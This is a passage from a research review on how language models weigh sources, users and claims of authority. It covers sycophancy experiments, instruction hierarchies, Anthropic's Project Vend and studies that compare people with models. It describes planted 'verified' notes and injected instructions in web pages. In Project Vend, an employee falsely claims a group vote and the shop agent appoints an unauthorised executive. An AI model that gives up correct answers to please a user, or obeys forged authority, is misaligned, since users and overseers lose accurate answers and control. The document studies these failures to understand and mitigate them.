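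### Impressive names on implausible claims

Uranus and Saturn are both plausible answers to a trivia question for someone who doesn't know the answer. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) instead tested the effect of authority on claims that differed in plausibility. They asked four models to rate 12 health statements on a seven-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". Four statements were clearly false, such as the claim that monosodium glutamate (MSG) destroys neurons as soon as someone eats it. Four overstated a real effect, and four made a defensible point in absolute terms, such as the claim that walking more than 7,500 steps a day has no further benefit.

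Each model then wrote a claim contradicting its own rating. The researchers attributed that claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), with evidence ranging from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200. The model then rated the original statement again.

Qi and Lerman report that the models were nearly immune to persuasion on the clearly false statements. Their main measure, which they call trust elasticity, makes this look more complete than it was:

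TE = (shift towards the opposing claim) / (authority level × evidence level)

Both levels run from 1 to 4, so a two-point shift scores 2 when it follows a Reddit user citing a pilot study, but only 0.125 when it follows the WHO citing the large trial. Dividing by authority hides its effect, which is visible in the raw shifts that Qi and Lerman give in an appendix. In all four models, these shifts rose with the authority of the source, reaching between one and two points towards the false statement for the WHO. No model came to favour the false statement, but a prestigious source weakened their rejection of it.

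The appendix describes a backfire on the absolutist statements, in which models hold to their original view more firmly as the source becomes more authoritative. The main text reports that models were persuaded on these statements, with no consistent backfire. The two accounts probably conflict because the appendix reports movement up or down the scale without regard to where the model started. If a model agreed with a statement at first, the opposing claim was meant to make it disagree, so a lower rating means that the claim worked. On this reading, authority made the opposing claim more persuasive for both kinds of statement.

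The appendix needs caution because one of its elasticity scores for the WHO and the large trial would require a shift of eight points on a scale where the largest possible shift is six. The study does not establish that appeals to authority backfire, and its evidence on false statements comes from only four examples.

Shifting slightly towards a false statement can be a reasonable response if the WHO really announced it. But the WHO is very unlikely to announce that MSG destroys neurons on contact, so a careful reader should doubt that such a message came from the WHO. The experiment did not measure whether the models doubted this.

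### When deference to a named source is reasonable

For a question with two possible answers, Bayes' rule gives a simple test. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a source that disagrees with it is right with probability c. The odds that the source has the right answer are

((1 − p) / p) × (c / (1 − c))

These odds favour the source only if c is greater than p, so a reader should give up its own answer when it expects the source to be right more often than it would be.

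By this test, OLMo-3.1's high flip rate is less alarming, because it answered only 47% of its trivia questions correctly without help and almost any informed source would have improved its score. Grok-4.20 answered 91% correctly but still gave up 87.5% of its right answers. That makes sense only if there was good reason to expect verified sources to be right more than about 90% of the time. The comparison is rough, because a model's confidence varies from answer to answer.

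The test also assumes that the source exists. Kumar and Chopra's note did not identify the source or who had verified it, and anyone who can add text to a model's input can write "verified". As with a forged sender's name, a 10% chance that someone planted the note limits the likelihood ratio to 10. A model that is 95% sure of its own answer should then raise the probability of the note's answer from 5% to only about 34%, so it should keep its own answer.

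Where a note appears affects how often models follow it, but the pattern does not suggest that they are judging its origin. Qwen3.5 followed a wrong verified source 85% of the time when the note was in the user's message, 41% when it was in a retrieved document and 27% when it was in the system message. Caution about retrieved documents would be sensible, since strangers may have written them. But such caution would not explain the even lower figure for the system message, which the application's developer normally writes and which is usually the best authenticated part of the input.

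Deference should also vary with the source's reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested this by stating how often the source was right. On a question with four options, a source with accuracy c names the right option with probability c and each wrong option with probability (1 − c)/3, so the log-odds of the option it names should change by

log(3c / (1 − c))

A source with 25% accuracy, which is chance, should not change a model's answer, and a less accurate source should move the model away from the suggested answer. A Qwen model and a Gemma model moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was at or below chance, although they could move away from it when the prompt gave explicit reasons for distrust. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* also shows that a simple reward for following hints during training can make a model respond to sources that supply no information.

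Most texts do not state a source's accuracy, so the model has to estimate it. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' updates correlated more with a source's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations were close to zero. This fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that models prefer large newspapers and popular accounts. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

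Part of the problem is that the models often misjudge how reliable sources are. In one analysis, the size of their updates had a correlation of 0.089 with an external measure of source reliability and 0.46 with the models' own ratings of the same sources. The models were partly acting on their own ratings, so better information about sources might help them more than a general instruction to be sceptical.

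A source can be expert on one subject and ignorant of another, so a single reliability score for each source would be too crude. Models make some allowance for this. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), models rated meaningless statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. Most rated New Age language as more credible when it came from the spiritual leader, but he had no such advantage when the statements used the vocabulary of physics. The models were responding to the fit between the speaker's role and the style of the language. That fit is a useful cue when a doctor writes about medicine, but here it led models to rate meaningless statements as more credible.

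A fabricated statistic should also reduce trust in the source that offers it. Yet some models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* pointed out the fabrication in their written reasoning and still endorsed the source.

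## How language models respond to users and to senders they cannot verify

A chatbot's user is one of its sources of information. For example, a student might ask a chemistry question and add that she thinks the answer is B, without giving a reason. Models often accept such claims anyway. Researchers call this factual sycophancy when the model would have recognised the claim as false if the user had not seemed to believe it.

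### Two explanations of sycophancy

The usual explanation is that training rewards models for winning approval. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. This rewards agreement even when the person is mistaken. On this account, the model is like an employee who praises her manager's bad idea to his face but would give a colleague a different opinion.

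In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that this explanation overstates the user's role. Models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the text they receive, a process called in-context updating. They need this ability to use a document that corrects something outdated in their training. A user's opinion is also information in the text, and on this view a sycophantic model gives it more weight than it deserves as evidence.

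The explanations predict different behaviour. If models seek approval, they should follow the user more readily than anyone else, and less readily when the user will not see the answer. If they give evidence too much weight, they should follow other people's claims as well as the user's, follow credible sources more than the user, and give the same answer whoever will read it.

### Changing who makes the claim

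Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked most plausible.

The models gave up some right answers no matter who endorsed a wrong one. A user's opinion swayed them more than the opinion of a friend or an unnamed third person, but much less than a claim from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. The approval explanation predicts that the user would have more influence than the third person, but the evidence explanation better fits the larger influence of experts and textbooks.

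An answer influenced models especially strongly when it came from a lookup tool they had called themselves. Most models shifted toward the answer nearly as much when the user only said that a tool had returned it. A careful reader would discount the user's report more heavily, because anyone can claim to have looked something up.

The researchers also told models that a source had been right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as the stated accuracy rose. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the source's answer 5%. By the same rule as for four options, learning the source's answer multiplies the odds of that answer against the model's by 9c/(1 − c), where c is the source's accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the source's answer is half as likely as the model's own, so the model should keep its answer. At 90%, the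 source's answer is 4.5 times as likely, so the model should switch, even if that answer later turns out to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available at the time.

In another test, the user endorsed one wrong answer and an outside source endorsed a different one. When the models changed their answers, they sided more often with the source that seemed more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. If the models mainly tended to agree with users, they should have sided with the user more often.

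### Whether it matters that the user is watching

The most direct test of the approval explanation varied only who would see the model's answer. In one condition, the model was told that the user would see it and could respond. In the other, it was told that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

This could have happened because the models ignored the information about the audience. To check this, Shapira and colleagues asked the models who would receive the answer, and added a side task in which the best choice sometimes depended on whether the user would see it. They report that the models understood who the audience was and used that information when it mattered.

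The result is good evidence against the idea that models work out what will please the reader. It is weaker evidence about where sycophancy comes from. Training for approval could have taught models to overvalue users' claims, and that habit would persist whoever the reader is. In both conditions, the model was also told that only factual correctness would affect its score, which may have reduced the incentive to please. The approval explanation may therefore be right about the cause of sycophancy, even if the evidence explanation better describes what models now do.

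### Why less sycophantic models also ignore good advice

If deference to users is part of a general readiness to update, a model that resists its user may also resist a textbook. Shapira and colleagues checked this with questions that the model had first answered correctly half the time. The suggestion was wrong for those questions and right for the others.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
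|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Half of the changes would have been improvements, so these are not flip rates. They are also a poor guide to accuracy, because on this mixture a model that accepted every suggestion and a model that accepted none would both end up with half of the questions right. Opus 5's 27% could mean that it accepted about half of the credible sources' true suggestions and none of their false ones, which would be excellent judgement, or that it accepted 27% of each. Sonnet 5's result is less ambiguous, because to reach 98% overall it must have accepted at least 96% of the false suggestions. Yet Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the user and the credible source, with a gap of 20 percentage points against 6 for Opus 5.

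Differences between models could just reflect how sure each was of its first answer. The researchers therefore also varied the instructions given to a single model, using two prompts that were meant to reduce sycophancy and mentioned only the user. With these prompts, models adopted fewer suggestions from users, but also fewer from credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 in two small open-weight models, for which the researchers also altered internal activations.

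A correlation this high means that the interventions that most reduced deference to users also most reduced deference to experts, though the two reductions may have differed in size. The correlation probably rests on few data points, since there were only four frontier models and two prompts. Still, the side effect makes sense if the same process handles claims from users and experts. Because a model cannot identify which of its answers are wrong, a prompt that makes it keep its answers also makes it keep the wrong ones.

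To find out whether the two behaviours share parts of the model's machinery, the researchers removed some of its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. They used the two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much a sycophantic response would lose in probability if they set w to zero. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, the estimated change in ℓ is

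−w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A large positive value means the response depends on that weight. The researchers averaged this value over 512 sycophantic responses, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights, about one in ten million, to zero.

Removing the selected weights reduced sycophancy, including on new questions and with new wording, and left reading, factual recall and programming close to normal. Removing random weights of similar size did little harm to general performance either, so the models evidently could work about as well without a thousand weights. But the models without the selected weights were also less willing to accept answers from experts, reference works and tools. They accepted fewer useful corrections as well as fewer harmful ones, although the researchers had not used any examples of deference to outside sources when choosing the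 weights.

When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as in the original selection. When they used different examples of sycophancy instead, 70% to 85% were the same. The models therefore seem to use some of the same weights to respond to users and to sources, which is compatible with Kumar and Chopra's finding that some models respond to the two through partly separate directions. Both models in this test are small and old, and nobody can run the test on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 without access to their weights.

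The results also concern only factual claims. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes models praise users' work excessively or approve of their moral views. A tendency to seek approval may explain more of those behaviours, since they do not depend on a factual claim that the model could mistake for evidence.

### Persuasion over several turns

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested how six models respond to repeated attempts to persuade them, over up to four turns. The 1,236 yes-or-no questions covered general facts, medical research and whether online posts were hateful. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, the researchers asked for the model's answer separately and kept that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not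 affect later turns.

Resistance here is the percentage of questions on which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. This includes questions the model got wrong from the start, so it slightly overstates resistance. The table shows averages across the three subjects. In the last two columns, a note described the persuader as a supervisor or as a member of the model's own group.

| Model | No description | Supervisor | Same group |
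|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 68.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 49.3% | 44.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 32.5% | 27.4% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 21.7% | 12.6% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Four models were between 3 and 9 points easier to persuade when the sender claimed authority. Mistral 7B was much harder to persuade when the sender claimed authority or claimed to belong to its group. Larger models were not always harder to persuade, since the smaller Qwen model resisted better than the larger one. All six models are far behind the current frontier, so how easily each was persuaded matters less than the fact that authority had no consistent effect.

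The effect of the extra turns is less clear. In Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of the changes came right after the first message. The published averages for when the other models changed position appear to include conversations in which they never did, because one average is later than the last point at which a change was possible.

Huang and colleagues also tested some defences. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. In a separate set of tests, telling models to maintain correct answers made all of them more resistant, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60% to 95% and Qwen 2.5-7B's only from 39% to 42%. Training models on examples of their own failures raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 98.6% but barely affected the Llama models. These scores measure only resistance to false claims, so such defences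 also need to be tested on whether models still accept true corrections.

Each conversation took place in a single session, so this study did not test whether rapport or a long history with a user makes a model easier to persuade. Unlike a friend's memory, a model's history with a user consists of whatever earlier text the application supplies, which the application may have shortened. According to OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, developers can also supply replies in the model's name that the model never wrote. A model therefore cannot take an apparent record of past dealings as proof that they happened.

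### Whose instructions count

Believing a claim is one thing and obeying an instruction is another. For instructions, developers have published rules about who takes priority. OpenAI's Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority, from highest to lowest:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's other rules, and messages that OpenAI adds |
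| Developer | The person or company building an application on the model |
| User | The person using the application |
| Guideline | Defaults that a developer or user can change, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, files and the model's own earlier messages |

When two instructions conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence, or the later one if both come from the same level. For example, a user of a shop's chatbot cannot override the shop's instruction not to discuss competitors. The model should ignore instructions inside a web page or an email unless someone with authority has told it to follow them, as when a user asks it to carry out the steps on a company's help page. Under the Model Spec, if those steps look out of place, the model should ask the user before doing anything with serious consequences, because an outsider may have changed the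 page.

Anthropic has a comparable document, called a constitution. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic published the current version on 21 January and uses it in training, where Claude criticises and revises its own answers according to the document's principles. Anthropic lists three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The list does not include the sender of an email that Claude reads for a user.

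Authority to give instructions is separate from credibility. A tool result has no authority under OpenAI's rules, but it may be the best evidence the model has, and the model can accept its answer to a factual question without breaking those rules. A user has the right to tell the model what to do, but that right does not make the user more reliable on factual matters such as chemistry. Sycophancy can be seen as a confusion of authority with credibility, in which the model treats the user's right to give instructions as a reason to believe the user's claims.

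The ranking also depends on labels that the model cannot check. A message's role, such as "developer" or "user", shows which part of the application supplied the text, not who typed it. OpenAI notes that developers may use the user role for any data they want to give the model, and that a model reached through its programming interface cannot tell whether there is a separate user. If a thief types on a stolen phone, the message has the same role as one from the owner. Text from an article also has the user's role when the user pastes it in without quotation marks.

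### How well the ranking holds

OpenAI has measured how closely its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the document. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Respect for the order of authority also improved, but these percentages cover the whole document, including honesty and style.

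The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also received the highest score. Guo and Wolfe validated its instructions against human judgements, but a model may still be lenient towards answers like its own. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests do not reflect how often each situation arises or how much it matters. Most importantly here, the scores do not measure how often a false claim of authority overrides the ranking, because the conversations were everyday ones, with no deliberate attempts to deceive the model and no tasks in which it acted on its own.

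### An election that one employee decided

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a case of this outside a test set. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop for Anthropic's staff. In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, without special defences against manipulation. The overseers had decided to give Claudius a second AI agent as its manager, and they held a vote on the manager's name.

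One employee, Mihir, proposed the name "Big Dawg". Another told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed them. The same person then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The overseers had to step in and give the post to Seymour Cash, the agent they had planned to appoint.

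The employee made a false claim about what other people had authorised, but did not pretend to be someone else. Claudius accepted one person's word for many people's votes. A ranking of instructions offers little protection against this, because a model that follows the ranking still has to decide what those above the user have approved, and it may take the user's word for that. Claudius also confused naming an agent with choosing an executive.

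The same readiness to believe colleagues helped on another occasion. Claudius and Seymour Cash were about to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, but Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent that discounted everything its customers said might have kept its manager but broken the law. Shapira and colleagues measured this trade-off.

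Adding a second agent, the manager Seymour Cash, as a check did not help much. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots, so the manager's approval added little independent evidence. Prompting Claudius to follow procedures, such as looking up prices and delivery times before making an offer, worked better. Requiring Claudius to consult a voting record that customers could not edit would have served the same purpose as an accounts clerk's phone call, though Anthropic does not report trying this.

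Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because training models to be helpful made them act like a friend trying to be nice. This is close to the approval explanation, but it is an impression rather than the result of a comparison. The employees were also trying to trick the agent for fun, so the case does not show how often ordinary customers would succeed. Anthropic has since released newer models.

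### Learning how far to rely on a partner

Claudius might have done better if it had learned from experience whose word to trust. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether seven models can learn how much to rely on an imperfect partner. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions. At each decision, the model could delegate a job, check the partner's work, help the partner improve or do the job itself. It then saw whatever feedback that choice produced.

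The instructions stated the costs and the probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. If h is the history so far, a is an action, c is its immediate cost and o is the feedback that follows, the expected total cost of the action is

Q(h, a) = E[c | h, a] + Σ P(o | h, a) × V(h, a, o)

V is the lowest expected cost of the remaining decisions once the model has seen the feedback. Information has value under this formula because an action that has a higher immediate cost can still be best overall if its feedback improves later decisions.

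In one scenario, two advisers recommend different routes. Reserving both routes costs slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but the model learns only that at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right and lowers the expected total cost over all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. The last column of the table covers 15 scenarios of this kind.

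| Model | All three decisions best | Chose to learn about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was close to perfect. The other models usually detected evidence about a partner but did not always choose the right response. In one scenario, the best choice was to keep the existing contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they chose too much both times. They adopted the performance contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure.

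Most models also checked too much. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to pay for a test, Gemini paid in 26 and Sonnet in 29. The models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the decision. But Sonnet overlooked information it could have gained as a by-product of ordinary work. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, it always bought the useful test when one was offered, but never delegated the job when doing so would have taught it something, taking the immediate saving instead.

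Sonnet 5 is also the model that accepted 98% of credible sources' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. It could only answer the question there, but here it could pay for a check. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the results suggest that a model can be too trusting when it has to answer at once and too cautious when it can run a check first.

In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. A model that knew how reliable a partner was could still rely on it too much or too little.

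The scenarios leave out the difficulty that misled Claudius. Each scenario stated in advance how the partner's performance could vary, and there was no doubt about whose work the model was judging. In a real inbox, a model would have to estimate that variation from text, and a sender's good record would help only if the next message under that name came from the same sender.

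## What people and models do differently with the same messages

Few experiments have given people and language models the same messages. Comparing results from separate studies is a poor substitute, because a compliance rate, such as the 72% in the Indiana experiment, measures something different from a flip rate, such as Grok-4.20's 87.5%.

### Why results from separate studies mislead

Even when two studies use the same measure, a small change in the question can reverse the comparison. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive, and asked whether each writer was lying. Each model judged the same reviews under three prompts. The table shows how many reviews two of the models judged honest.

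| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Haiku | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the writer was lying or telling the truth | 79.5% | 57.5% |
| Warns that the text might be deceptive | 65.5% | 49.5% |
| States that half of the texts are deceptive | 55.5% | 56.5% |

In earlier research, people judged 59% to 64% of messages honest. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged a much larger share honest under the first prompt and a smaller share under the third.

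Barkett and colleagues tested no people, but they conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have less truth bias than other models and more than humans. Their averages do not support the comparison with humans. On average, the three main reasoning models judged 59.3% of the reviews honest, which is at the bottom of the human range, and two of the three were below that range. The reviews also come from a collection published in 2011, so the models may have seen them in training.

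### Judging whether a message is honest

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock gave people and models different prompts and had them judge whether messages were honest. People were right 50% to 53% of the time. The models judged 67% to 99% of messages honest, and GPT-4 did not flag possible deception unless the prompt mentioned it.

The models' judgements also depended more on the prompt than people's did. In earlier results listed by Barkett and colleagues, GPT-3.5 judged 99.4% of messages honest when the question was neutral and 66.7% when the prompt said that half were deceptive. People's rates varied by no more than five points across prompts.

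*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) later found the opposite bias, towards judging statements to be lies, when Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people in 12 studies. In one study, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. With equal numbers of each, it would have judged 17% of the statements honest. When people talked about their friends, however, the model leaned towards believing them and was most accurate, at 57.7%.

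These were audio and video recordings, so they are weak evidence about text, and all the models are now old. Still, the results do not support the idea that models have one fixed level of trust that is higher or lower than people's.

### Replies that changed someone's mind

The largest matched comparison uses ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) paired 3,016 replies that had earned a delta with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, read each reply separately and judged whether it would change the poster's view. In the main condition, the model played the role of the poster.

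The researchers measured agreement between the models and the posters with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the share of cases on which two judges agree and e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that guessed would match the posters half the time, however often it said yes. Kappa is therefore 2p − 1, where p is the share of replies on which a model matched the posters. The models scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5), so they matched the posters on 54% to 59% of the replies.

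Some models accepted far too many replies and others far too few. The table shows rates calculated from the published errors of three models.

| Model | Accepted successful replies | Accepted unsuccessful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% |

The prompt omitted the fact that half of the replies had succeeded, so a model that predicted most arguments on an internet forum would fail would look resistant, even if that prediction was reasonable.

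The models' low agreement with the posters does not prove that models respond to arguments differently from people. No other people made the same judgements, and a stranger might also struggle to guess which reply had convinced a particular poster. Some labels are unreliable too, because a reply counts as unsuccessful if it persuaded the poster only after further discussion.

Comparing the features that made replies persuasive is more informative, because individual posters' quirks matter less across thousands of replies. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both people and models. Replies that introduced new content were more persuasive to people (odds ratio 1.15) but less persuasive to models (0.91). Words such as "we" and "our", which appeal to a shared identity, made no reliable difference to people and made models less likely to accept a reply.

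Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for logical argument, emotional appeal and appeals to credibility, such as personal experience, expertise or an authoritative source. Replies with all three persuaded 57% of posters, while the models accepted 66% of them on average. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters, but the models accepted only 24% of them. The researchers conclude that models give too much weight to credibility and too little to emotion, compared with people.

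The evidence for the emotional half of this conclusion is weak, because only about 60 replies (1%) relied on emotion alone. With so few, the true rate at which such replies persuade people could be anywhere from about 30% to 54%. Even fewer replies relied on credibility alone, and these persuaded people (31%) and models (30%) about equally often. Models were more receptive than people to replies that combined credibility with other appeals, but four of the eight models accepted too many replies in general. A link to an outside source, which is also a credibility cue, raised the odds of persuasion slightly more for people than for models.

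Other research offers some evidence that people are wary of credibility appeals. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people debate GPT-5 and report their belief after each of its messages. In 32 standard debates, people's beliefs changed less when GPT-5 relied more on credibility, and the same was true in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. This is only a correlation, and a persuader may turn to authority when its other arguments are failing.

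### Playing a reader and being persuaded

A model that plays a ChangeMyView poster starts from an opinion that someone else wrote and that the model may never have given itself. Accepting a reply in that role is therefore different from changing its own answer, which flip-rate experiments measure.

The models' role also had a large effect. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's response as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became more resistant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave the same judgement in both roles for only 41% of the replies. The researchers link this to sycophancy, because a model playing the poster receives the argument directly and may be more likely to accept it. The experiment is therefore best read as a test of whether models can stand in for human readers, as some social scientists hope.

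Moore and colleagues tested this use of models too. Their human participants formed two groups of similar size, one whose views hardly changed and another whose views moved by about 44 points out of 100. They then put simulated readers in the same kind of debate and had GPT-5.4 rate how human the real and simulated participants seemed. Real people scored 80 out of 100, and an ordinary model told to act as the reader scored 65. A program that tracked several related beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81. Using a model as the judge is a weakness, because it may miss differences that people would notice.

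### A scientist and a spiritual leader

In 2022, Hoogeveen and colleagues published an experiment on what they call the Einstein effect, the credibility a statement gains from its source. They asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate grand but meaningless statements, including one about exploring the cosmos "as an interface between faith and empathy", attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the scientist.

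For *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan sampled 301 of these participants and gave six models the same combinations of statement and source that each participant had seen. The models answered both as themselves and as the participant, whose background and attitudes were in the prompt. Guan also wrote two equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The table shows how much higher readers rated the scientist than the spiritual leader on a seven-point scale. Negative numbers mean they rated the leader higher.

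| Reader | New Age wording | Physics wording |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.64 | Not tested |
| Models answering as participants | −0.84 to −0.02 | +0.33 to +1.61 |
| Models answering as themselves | −4.60 to −0.53 | −0.46 to +1.02 |

With the New Age wording, models favoured the spiritual leader over the scientist in ten of the twelve combinations of model and format, and rated them about equally in the other two. With the physics wording, they favoured the scientist in ten of the twelve. Most of this change came from the leader's rating, which fell in every combination; the scientist's never rose by as much as a point.

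The models therefore gave more credit to a speaker whose role fitted the wording, while people seem to rely more on a general rule that scientists should be believed. It is unknown whether people would also mark down a spiritual leader who talked about physics. The size of the reversal is uncertain because there were only two statements of each kind.

Guan compared people and models on a second task, using an earlier experiment with 1,004 participants. The participants rated their confidence in a belief, then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief had called the mechanism behind it "a mystery". Their confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models answered as the same participants, their confidence fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points for scientific beliefs but hardly changed for religious ones. The models' initial ratings were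 close to the human ones, so checking only those would not have revealed the difference.

Guan suggests two causes. People who write about religion often accept mystery, while those who write about science treat it as a gap to fill, and models may have learned this pattern. Developers may also train models to respect religious belief. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

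### Trust in Turkish grammar

Researchers can measure trust indirectly in Turkish by looking at which of two past-tense endings speakers choose. The ending *-DI* usually indicates that the speaker saw the event or is committed to the claim, while *-mIş* indicates hearsay or inference. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means "Ahmet saw Ali," and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means "Apparently, Ahmet saw Ali."

Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences about the past. Some sentences began with a reliable source, such as a text alert from the municipality about the water supply, and others with a less reliable one, such as the lady next door. All the information was second-hand, so only the trustworthiness of the source differed. Among answers that used either ending, people chose *-DI* 67.7% of the time for reliable sources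 and 51.8% for less reliable ones.

Ten open models completed a larger set of 200 sentences, which included those the people had seen. Results varied with the model and the prompt, and many answers used neither ending. Gemma-3-27B was the most consistent. When prompted for a past-tense word, it used *-DI* 97.9% of the time for reliable sources and 84.5% for unreliable ones. Orbita used *-DI* significantly more often for unreliable sources than for reliable ones under one prompt, but not under the others.

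Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that people and models clearly differ. That holds for most of these models, but their third test was too small to establish it for the best ones. In that test, models chose between two completed words, and a version of Gemma 2 adapted to Turkish chose *-DI* 16 points more often for reliable sources, about the same difference as in people. The result was not significant after correction for the number of models tested, partly because there were only 100 sentences of each kind. Eight models leaned in the same direction as people, though most only slightly.

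### A speaker's motives

A careful reader also considers what the writer wants. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it had private funding. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) argues that several known failures of language models, including sycophancy and obedience to malicious instructions, can be seen as a lack of this kind of vigilance.

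*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with people who rated the same four motives (duty, concern for others, self-interest and rivalry) in the same scenario. The first-hand version had 125 people and the second-hand version had 742.

If models expect too little malice, as the title states, they should also be too ready to trust a sender who has a reason to lie, although ratings of motives do not measure how much a reader would discount that sender's word. A model can also be too suspicious in a different task. In one of the lie-detection studies, Gemini 1.5 Flash suspected most honest speakers of lying.

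### Which cues have been compared

The table lists the matched evidence for each cue.

| Cue | Matched comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert label | Yes | People favoured a scientist on New Age statements, and most models favoured a spiritual leader |
| Friend | None found | – |
| Repetition | None found | – |
| Emotional appeal | Yes, but with few examples | Emotion alone persuaded 42% of people, and models accepted 24% of the same replies |
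| Motive | Yes, for ratings of motives | Models reported less malice and more virtue than people |
| Channel | None found | – |

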